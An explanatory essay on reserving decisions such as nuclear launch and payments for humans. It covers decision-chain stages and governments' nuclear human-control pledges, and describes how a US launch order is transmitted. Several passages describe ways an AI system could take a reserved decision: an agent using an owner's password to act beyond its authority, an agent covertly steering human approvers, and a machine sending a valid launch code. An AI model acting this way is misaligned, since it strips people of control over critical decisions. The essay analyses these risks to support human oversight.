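# Reserving critical decisions for humans: nuclear launch, weapons release, power and payments

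## What does it mean to reserve a decision for humans?

To reserve a decision for humans is to make a rule, called a reservation, that only a human may take it, whatever AI is able to do. The best-known examples concern nuclear weapons. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have each made some public commitment to human control over them, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed this principle. People have since suggested similar limits for other weapons, for running power grids and for payments between banks.

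A rule that reserves a decision for humans must specify the decision, as "Only the president may order a nuclear launch" does. "Humans should stay in charge of high-stakes matters" is too vague, because nobody can tell from it which acts are off limits to a machine. The rule must also still apply when AI becomes better at the decision than any person, because a rule that would lapse at that point is only a judgement about current technology.

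The closest idea in the academic literature is the "Non-Delegable Core" in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), a work on how states should use algorithms. It holds that governments cannot legitimately delegate certain decisions to algorithms "regardless of technical capability": those that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or call for moral judgement in context. It also requires a human agent to be present in the act of deciding, accountable for the decision and traceable to it. Because the core is defined by broad categories, someone must still decide whether it includes cases such as a parking fine, which is coercive but small and easy to reverse.

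General human oversight is looser than a reservation and usually a matter of degree. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) sets out a graded scheme in which AI may propose decisions under mandatory human supervision in areas such as content moderation, but may serve only as a support tool in high-risk operations such as robotic surgery or the use of autonomous weapons. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, requires more evidence for deployment the more autonomy a robot is to have, so a developer who gathers enough evidence can earn more autonomy for the machine. Under a reservation, the machine may not decide unless the rule is repealed, however much evidence the developer gathers.

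### The six stages of a decision

A decision happens in steps, and AI can take over some of them without the others. It helps to split the process into a decision chain of six stages: detect, assess, recommend, authorise, execute and stop.

The owner of a small building firm might use an AI agent to pay suppliers. The agent finds a £4,800 invoice from a timber merchant in the inbox (detect), checks it against the order and the delivery note (assess), and proposes paying it on Friday (recommend). Someone with the right to spend the firm's money approves the payment (authorise). The instruction goes to the bank and the money moves (execute). Until the money moves, somebody may still be able to cancel the payment (stop).

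*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control of any kind as needing a repeating loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The six stages divide that loop more finely. The extra detail matters most in the middle, where a single "decision-making" step would not distinguish the agent that recommends a payment from the owner who authorises it.

Three common terms describe where the person sits on this chain. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the specific action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under full automation the person has no place in the chain at all. For the timber invoice, the three arrangements look like this:

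| Stage | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect, assess, recommend | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Authorise | Owner approves this payment | Agent | Agent |
| Execute | Agent instructs the bank | Agent instructs the bank | Agent instructs the bank |
| Stop | Owner refuses or cancels | Owner cancels, if she notices in time | Agent, or nobody |

The top row is the same in every column. A human in the loop may have had no part in finding the facts, weighing them or framing the choice, and may know only what the machine shows on the screen about the matter.

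The word "specific" matters too. Under a 2012 US Department of Defense definition quoted by the Arms Control Association, a human is in the loop of a weapon when the system needs an operator to select and authorise "specific targets". Suppose the owner tells her agent to pay any invoice under £5,000 that matches an order. She has set a policy, perhaps a sensible one, but the agent pays for the timber without asking her. By the Pentagon's standard she is not in the loop for that payment, though she would probably say she controls the firm's money.

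Reserving the payment decision for humans therefore requires a human in the loop at the authorise stage. A human on the loop is not enough, because the agent makes the decision and the owner only has a chance to undo it. That chance is very useful when a payment waits until Friday, but of little use when it leaves within a second.

Ordinary users seem to make a similar distinction. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents in everyday life and at work, participants made separate judgments about how much work an AI should carry out and who should have authority over consequential decisions. The study suggests agents with adjustable boundaries, so that a user can delegate the work but still require approval at chosen points.

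### Authority and ability

Reserving a decision for humans settles who has the legal authority to make it. A rule can deny others that authority and still leave them physically able to act.

Suppose the building firm adopts a written policy that only the owner may approve payments, but the agent logs in to the bank with her password to read the statements. The agent can then pay the timber merchant even though it has no authority to do so. *ARC* distinguishes capability, which is a property of the system, from permission, which depends on where and under what oversight the system works, so a robot that can give medication is not automatically permitted to give it in a clinic.

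*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes two ways that a decision reserved for humans can pass to an AI system. The system may have technical access beyond its authorisation, like the agent with the password, or it may influence the person who holds the authority, without needing access itself. Technical controls can prevent the first. The bank could enforce the written policy by requiring a code from a device in the owner's pocket, but such a device would not stop the agent from persuading the owner. In a trial cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), people whose AI agent had covert instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. An approver needs adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. Without these, a person may be signing off on a choice the system has made.

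A chokepoint is a step that an activity must pass through and that is hard to route around. The code from the pocket device is a chokepoint if the bank accepts no payment without it. If the agent can persuade the bank's helpline to waive the code, or can pay the merchant from another account, the code isn't a chokepoint, even if the policy requires it. So reserving a decision for humans creates a chokepoint only when the machinery enforces the law or policy.

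Leverage is the ability to change what another party does by granting or withholding something it needs. A chokepoint can provide leverage, but only over a party that needs what passes through it. The owner's code gives her leverage over the timber merchant, who wants £4,800, but not over a passer-by.

### Two purposes

The usual reason to reserve a decision for humans is to prevent accidents and unauthorised acts. If a sensor fails, a model misreads a pattern or an intruder sends a false command, a person at the authorise stage can catch the error before it does harm. Governments mostly give this reason. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control, for example, calls for human control of weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions".

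The other purpose is to keep people necessary. If an AI system, or a company or state that relies on one, can get what it needs only with human approval, people can respond to defiance by withholding that approval. They lose this leverage if machines can do every step themselves. The hope is that reserving enough well-chosen decisions would leave an AI system with little to gain from disobedience, though this depends on what the system needs and how else it could get it.

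Chin and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever rebels. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and people can lose that through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it. They cite work by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) on gradual disempowerment, in which economies, cultures and states slowly stop reflecting human preferences until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. They also divide control into levels, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. This gives some support for reserving a few decisions for humans and delegating the rest. But people could keep control of every nuclear launch and still lose control of the food supply.

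Preventing accidents and keeping people needed may call for human decisions at different points. To prevent accidents, the most dangerous act should be in the hands of a careful person with good information and time to think. People stay needed if they control a step that the AI system depends on, which may be dull. Nuclear launch is a good place for a human decision to prevent accidents but a poor one for keeping people needed, because it is hard to see why an AI system would ordinarily need a launch. Electricity and payments look more promising for keeping people needed, since AI runs on power and somebody has to pay for it.

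### Whether to reserve anything

Pope Leo XIV argued for reserving some decisions for humans on 30 October 2026, when he addressed a meeting of AI scientists and Vatican officials. The Pontifical Academy for Life had organised it with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. "Certain decisions must never be delegated," he said, in the English version quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He meant decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force, and he warned that a person whose name goes on a target list or into a border database can be reduced to a data point. In the Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he also urged the states about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

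His headline is stricter than the sentence that explains it. "Never delegated" would reserve such decisions for humans, but he then asks that they remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". A person on the loop, with good information and a working stop button, could arguably provide that.

The opposing view is that people should not refuse a better decision just because a machine made it. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for Axios, attributes a version of this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others. In this version, holding on to control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Proponents argue that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer, people should drive far less, or stop.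 *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) adds that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in setting bail, that AI systems have out-diagnosed many doctors, and that a fault, once found, can be easier to correct in an algorithm than in a person.

This argument is good for decisions that are made often and have results that can be counted, such as those in driving and setting bail. It is much weaker for nuclear launch, because there is no record of launch decisions, by people or machines, from which to compute an error rate, and correcting the algorithm afterwards would not undo a mistaken launch. And if the reason for reserving a decision is that people should govern themselves, or that someone should answer for a death, a machine's greater accuracy does not address it.

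Some people would hand AI far more than decisions about bail and driving. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the essayist Scott Alexander on a godlike AI that people were satisfied was fully aligned with human values: "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity." Critics call this position "handoverism". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and where most of humanity would get to consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also dislikes handover but thinks its opponents have no workable plan, because every alternative he knows of is either worse or unstable, apart from not building superintelligent AI at all. If he is right, reserving decisions for humans might last only until AI becomes superintelligent. But he is writing about the future of civilisation as a whole, and a rule about who may authorise a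 missile launch could be worth having in the meantime.

In November 2026 the heads of the AI companies began arguing over whether people should hand control of society to AI. In October Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures at OpenAI, had given a lecture at Harvard about a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will come to run society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He published the lecture as an essay on 18 November. A week later Mills reported, relying on unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, that some employees there had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who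 leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he wanted people to have agency over the future.

The report also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and had argued that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracies if their adversaries deployed them first. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Reserving a decision for humans rests on the same premise, that a human should make it even if the decision is worse.

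Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks will often save lives. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it was still fair to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover.

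Amodei's distinction works well for cars and drugs. It helps less with the decisions people most want to reserve, because firing a missile or cutting off a district's electricity is an exercise of public power as well as a task with a beginning and an end.

Anthropic's CEO complained that his rivals repeat slogans such as "human control and agency" while doing nothing different in their products, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more definite proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which was to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Reserving a decision for humans instead restricts what a system may decide, without limiting its ability.

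Nobody in the exchange named a decision that their own company would permanently keep from its models. Amodei came closest, with his view that AI should not build its own successors without meaningful human supervision. Anthropic is considering whether to require "human review and approval of certain decisions" as its agents take on more of the research behind new models, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* found that the company had not yet said which decisions.

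## What have governments promised about nuclear launch?

The AI companies have not named any decision that they would permanently keep from their models. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, however, have publicly endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan and the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Arms Control Association lists no promise from Israel or North Korea.

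The seven governments made their promises in working papers, policy reviews, speeches and meeting summaries, not in treaties. A government can abandon such promises much more easily than it can leave a treaty. The promises also cover different parts of the decision chain, which could matter a lot in a crisis.

Suppose software detects missile launches in satellite data, classifies them as an attack, shows a president three possible responses and recommends one. The president has a few minutes to decide and picks the recommended response. More software then passes the order to the missile crews. The government would have kept a promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the president made that decision, but it would probably have broken a promise of human control over everything that informs the decision and carries it out, because software did almost all of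 that work.

In January 2021, before governments made their promises about nuclear launch, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". This wording is clearer than any that governments later chose. It specifies the act, the stage of the decision and who may take it, which a rule reserving a decision for humans needs to do. The commission also wanted the United States to talk to Russia and to China about how AI might affect stability in a crisis.

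### The American, British and French wording

Britain made its first promise in June 2022, in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The government promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, and encouraged other nuclear states to do the same. This allowed it to use AI in those systems as long as political leaders kept control of the weapons.

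Two months later Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint working paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They committed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. This covers far more than the commission's sentence. Informing a decision includes detecting an attack, assessing it and recommending a response, and executing it includes everything from sending the order to firing the missile.

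The authorise stage is the only one the three governments did not spell out. They wrote of "sovereign decisions" and assumed that a person makes them. That assumption holds for every president and prime minister today, but a rule meant to last however capable AI becomes would be safer if it explicitly required a person to decide.

The word "critical" also leaves a loophole, because someone has to decide which actions count. Software that filters noise out of a radar signal may seem routine, but it could filter out a real missile or let through a false one. A government that wanted to automate the filtering could say that the critical action comes later, when an officer reads the result.

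In October 2022 the Biden administration repeated the promise in more specific terms in its Nuclear Posture Review, the document that sets out American nuclear policy, and extended it to ending a nuclear exchange. The administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

For firing a weapon, "in the loop" is stricter than "control and involvement" because it requires an operator to authorise each target. Its meaning is less clear for informing a president, since nobody authorises a target at that stage. An analyst who must approve each computer-generated warning before it goes further would presumably be in the loop. An analyst who sees only a summary of the warnings might be too, but the two arrangements give very different protection against a false alarm.

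More states took up the 2022 wording in 2024, at a summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit's outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, called human control and involvement in the same critical actions "especially crucial". Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States endorsed it, but China did not, as a reporter pointed out at a White House briefing that November.

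The Trump administration kept the promise but changed the wording. In May 2026, in its national report for that year's NPT review conference, it promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The 2022 review had required a human for every critical action. Removing the reference to critical actions could widen the promise, since it no longer depends on anyone's view of what is critical, and the words "in all cases" favour this reading. But the change could also loosen the promise, because one person involved in informing a decision and another in executing it might be enough to satisfy the new wording.

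France recalled the August 2022 commitment in its own report to the 2026 conference. The US Congress had meanwhile used a defence act to endorse a narrower principle about carrying out the president's decisions.

### What China has agreed to

China's clearest commitment dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House's own unsigned summary of the meeting, both presidents agreed on keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

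Asked how imminent the danger was, Sullivan replied that he did not think anybody had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He saw a longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in this area, and he thought a simple principle was a good place to start. He had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward. That administration restated the American promise in 2026, but in its own report rather than jointly with China.

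A reporter asked why China had accepted the principle in Lima after declining to sign the document in Seoul. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing and said only that the United States had secured this agreement since the leaders met at Woodside, California, a year earlier.

The wording suggests that China may have declined to endorse the Seoul text because it called for human involvement in informing and executing a nuclear decision as well as in making it. China may also have had other reasons, such as a dislike of the forum. The Lima sentence covers only authorisation, so a state could honour it while automating its early warning, its assessment of an attack and the transmission of orders. Even on authorisation, the Lima wording is weaker than the American commission's. "Human control over the decision" could perhaps allow a machine to decide while a person holds a veto, which "only human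 beings can authorize" would rule out.

China's November 2025 white paper on arms control called for human beings to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. This covers many more weapons than the Lima sentence but is less exact, so the Lima sentence remains China's stronger statement on nuclear use. A person can be responsible for a launch that a machine ordered, just as a minister is responsible for a department's mistakes. A weapon that fired by itself while an officer watched, ready to switch it off, could also be described as under human control.

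### Russia, India and Pakistan

Russia and India were late to take a position. The Arms Control Association lists nothing from either country before 2026 that deals specifically with nuclear weapons, so accounts from 2025 that say neither has a clear stance are now out of date.

In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The plural "decisions" might include putting forces on alert or moving warheads, as well as using the weapons. Misri's wording does not cover the information on which people would base those decisions.

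Russia's position is less clear. In its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. (The English is an unofficial machine translation, so the exact wording may be unreliable.) The statement seems to cover all nuclear weapons activities, but it doesn't tie the human role to any particular act, so it might still allow a machine to take some steps alone.

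The vagueness is consistent with Russia's general position. Commenting on a 2024 UN resolution about military AI, Russia accepted human control over weapons with AI as "an important constraint" and said that the person who decides to use force is responsible for that decision. But it opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The objection is partly fair, because governments have not agreed what "meaningful human control" requires, but they have not agreed what Russia's own phrase, "decisive role", requires either.

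Pakistan, by contrast, used the disputed term "meaningful human control" in its reply to the same UN resolution. It noted that some states had committed themselves to such control over decisions to employ nuclear weapons, and said it supports this principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Pakistan was supporting other countries' promises more than making one about its own arsenal. Its endorsement of the Seoul Blueprint goes further, because it accepts human involvement both before and after the decision, as the three Western powers do.

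### How much of the decision each promise covers

The table sets the statements against the decision chain. "Assumed" means that a government wrote as if a person decides, without promising it.

| Statement | Human role | Detect, assess, recommend | Authorise | Execute | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK strategy, June 2022 | Political control of the weapons | Not mentioned | Implied | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
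| US–UK–French paper, August 2022, and REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Control and involvement | Critical actions | Assumed | Critical actions | Not mentioned |
| US posture review, October 2022 | In the loop | Critical actions | Assumed | Critical actions | Ending nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Control | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Control and ultimate responsibility | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
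| Pakistan's reply to the UN | Meaningful control | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| India, February 2026 | Control | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| US treaty report, May 2026 | In the loop in all cases | Yes | Assumed | Yes | Ending nuclear use |
| Russian treaty report, 2026 | Decisive role and oversight | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The only joint promise between rivals, made in Lima, covers a single stage, the decision to launch. It is also the easiest promise to keep, because no leader is likely to want to give away the power to launch, and a government can keep it without changing how its warning systems work.

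The broader American, British and French wording addresses a more likely failure, in which a person makes the decision based on a machine's error. But it is harder to apply. A decision to use nuclear weapons is easy to recognize, but people who know the systems well could disagree about whether a given piece of software is critical to informing one. Sullivan's case for starting with the simple principle is roughly that a narrow rule rivals understand in the same way may be more useful to them than a broad one each interprets for itself. That case is weaker if nobody then builds on the principle.

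For a year and a half, hardly anyone acted on the promises. When the Arms Control Association reviewed them in July 2026, after the national reports to the treaty conference, it found no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations. It also found that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

### Resolution 80/23

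By then, other governments had tried to get them to move faster. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. This was the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of putting AI into those systems, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

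The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens with the Assembly's concerns that AI could reduce human control, distort the information on which leaders act and leave them less time to respond. AI could also malfunction, be hacked or produce hallucinations (confident but false outputs). Any of these might lead to an accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

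The Assembly then "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over NC3 systems, including those that contain AI. It urges nuclear-armed states that have not yet done so to publish policies to that effect, and to affirm that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asks them to tell relevant forums, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, how they carry out these policies. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as exchanging information, that reassure rivals about each other's intentions.

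This demand covers every stage of the decision chain, because NC3 runs from the first sensor to the last relay of an order. That makes it broader than most of the national promises. It is not especially strict, because a government could say that a person on the loop exercises oversight. The sentence about autonomous initiation is stricter, but a system that only recommended a launch would comply with it.

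The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly voting record. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had passed it on 6 November by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. None of the seven governments that had endorsed human control, or soon would, supported this resolution demanding it.

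Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani collected the reasons in a January 2026 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia thought the General Assembly should not discuss the matter until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored risks from AI outside NC3, and that it overlooked how much nuclear states differ in how they run these systems and what they disclose about them.

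The Western objection accurately describes the text. The Assembly acknowledged that AI could help verify disarmament and make it more transparent, but it did not mention better warning or more reliable communications. The three governments probably expected to use AI in NC3, or at least wanted to keep the option, since they insisted on its benefits there.

Mennesson and Harjani suggest another motive. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, but they can create expectations about how a responsible state behaves, and the nuclear powers wanted to avoid such expectations. This seems right, and it explains the vote better than the idea that the opponents had secretly rejected human control. A government can interpret its own promise as it likes, but once the Assembly has adopted a demand, 118 other governments can claim a say in what it means. The request to publish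 policies and explain how they work in practice would have been particularly unwelcome to militaries that disclose very little about NC3.

The United States also voted against a more general resolution on military AI, which the First Committee approved on the same day in November by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024. The other votes against came from Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Klare reports that the American delegation warned the general resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Britain and France did not vote against it, so they appear to have objected specifically to the nuclear text.

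In the last paragraph of resolution 80/23, the Assembly also placed AI in NC3, under the same title, on the provisional agenda of its eighty-first session, which began in September 2026. Mennesson and Harjani consider this the resolution's main achievement because it creates a standing place for non-nuclear states to raise the question. They think states must still work out some fairly basic issues there: how to define human control, what counts as oversight, and how to hold anyone accountable for secret systems.

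### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China discussed AI again in September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", a term Donald Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". According to the American account, both sides agreed to use it. The next exchange was due by November. The two governments also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, which some people likened to the "red telephone" of the Cold War (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

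China's foreign ministry confirmed the main points in a one-page statement. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the statement described a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents, a dialogue on AI in November, and a memorandum the two sides would sign on crisis communications between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw this as an effort to make the relationship's stability depend on more than the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

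These measures could improve nuclear safety by giving officials a way to ask about a strange event before acting on it, and a place to work out what "human control" means, but none of them reserves a decision for humans. Neither side has publicly explained the channel's purpose in detail. Stan (2026) observed in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such incidents would presumably include a malfunction in a nuclear warning system.

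Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This matches the American vote at the UN the year before. The United States appears willing to discuss AI directly with China but not to accept rules from a larger body.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying that super intelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human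 being involved".

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding applies to many more weapons than the Lima sentence did. It would cover a large conventional attack, which the two countries had not addressed in 2024. It also sets a weaker requirement, because a person can be involved in an operation by drafting the plan, watching a screen or approving a general policy months before. Bessent spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which, taken literally, means the machine decides. He was talking on television and may not have chosen the phrase carefully, but the agreement is known mainly through an interview, so there is no more reliable wording to consult.

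The word "major" is also unclear. It would surely cover any use of a nuclear weapon, but it might not cover a single drone strike, and a cyberattack on a power grid is a borderline case. Reuters also mentions "other safeguards" in the understanding but doesn't describe them.

The Chinese account is different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions or suggest that Trump and Xi reached an agreement about them. It also refers throughout to artificial intelligence, not super intelligence.

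The two accounts are compatible, since Xi's remark is broad enough to include military operations and governments often leave things out of a short summary. But Bessent called it an agreement, while the Chinese side presented it as Xi's view of what the countries ought to do. In Lima, the American readout had at least attributed a specific sentence to both leaders. A week after Bessent's interview, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

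On nuclear weapons, Shenzhen adds little to what the two countries had already said. The Lima sentence gives people control over the decision, which is more than involvement in it, and the American report of May 2026 also covers the steps before and after the decision. The new understanding would matter more as a reaffirmation, because it would show that Xi and a second American president, from a different party, both accept some form of the principle. It would show this only if Beijing regards the understanding as an agreement.

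On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for their countries' first three-way talks. They discussed nuclear arms for part of a meeting that lasted more than an hour, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026). They may not have discussed AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) reports that the talks produced general language on nuclear risks, without specific steps to put it into practice. Moscow had argued in 2025 that the nuclear powers should discuss AI in NC3 among themselves before the General Assembly did, and a meeting of the three largest would be an obvious place to start. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

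## How is a nuclear launch ordered, and where could AI enter?

Governments have promised that humans will make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that decision takes up only a few minutes of a longer process. The American process is the best documented. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and he needs nobody's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, neither Congress nor the military can overrule him.

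The president depends on the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network for nearly everything else. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that the American network has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and managing them. These cover the whole decision chain, from the first sensor to the last message, and the president personally carries out one stage of it.

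### From warning to launch

Officials settle much of the choice long before a crisis. Planners select targets and match weapons to them, lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict, and the resulting options go into a "black book". A military aide carries it near the president in a briefcase nicknamed the football. Knight-Boyle (2025) reports in *All the King's Weapons* that Jimmy Carter found the book too dense for a quick decision, so planners shortened it to a version that a later aide compared to a breakfast menu. A president can also ask for an option outside the book. Planners could put together a small new strike fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds of weapons.

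If Russia fired many intercontinental missiles at the United States, they would land in about thirty minutes. Satellites with infrared sensors would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground stations would pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command (which runs the nuclear forces) in Nebraska, and the Pentagon's command centre.

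Officers at NORAD and Strategic Command then report how confident they are that the attack is real. They watch automated displays and check them by speaking to staff at the sensor sites, and NORAD's commander has to judge whether the warning is valid. About ten minutes after launch, ground radars in places such as Greenland and Alaska should also detect the missiles. The military wants evidence from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, because a fault that causes a false alarm on an infrared satellite is unlikely to cause one on a radar. But the president may decide before the radar data arrives.

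The president hears of the attack through an emergency conference call. Normally the call starts with junior officers and adds more senior people as the evidence gets stronger, but in a massive surprise attack the Pentagon would probably bring him in immediately. The head of Strategic Command briefs him on his options. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that in exercises and real incidents the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. Blair put the shortest briefings at thirty seconds.

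If the president chooses to strike, he takes a few seconds to read out a code from a card called the biscuit to prove who he is. The Pentagon's command centre then sends a message of about 150 characters containing the war plan, the time to fire, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle says this step takes one minute, while Blair says it takes a couple of minutes.

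The missile crews compare the codes in the message with codes in their own safes, enter the number of the war plan and turn their keys at the set time. Land-based missiles can launch about two minutes after the order arrives. Submarines need about fifteen minutes, and bombers would take about eight hours to get near their targets. Each squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and any two crews can launch the missiles even if the other three refuse.

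Nobody can recall or disarm a missile once it has launched. Strategic Command could try to send a stop order while the crews were still preparing, but Blair thought it would almost certainly arrive too late.

The crews check a code, and if it matches they assume that the president gave the order. But the Pentagon's command centre and its backups hold that code, not the president. In principle, an intruder or a machine that could send a valid message from one of them could order a launch without the president. Reserving authorisation for a human is therefore only as reliable as the security of those command centres.

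### Launch on warning

The time pressure comes mostly from land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos that an enemy can target, so a president who waits may lose them. Under launch on warning, a country fires after detecting an attack but before the warheads land. The National Security Archive (2019) traces the idea to military planners in the 1960s and its adoption into American war plans to the Carter and Reagan administrations. American officials usually call it "launch under attack", which Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, consider misleading because no warhead has yet gone off.

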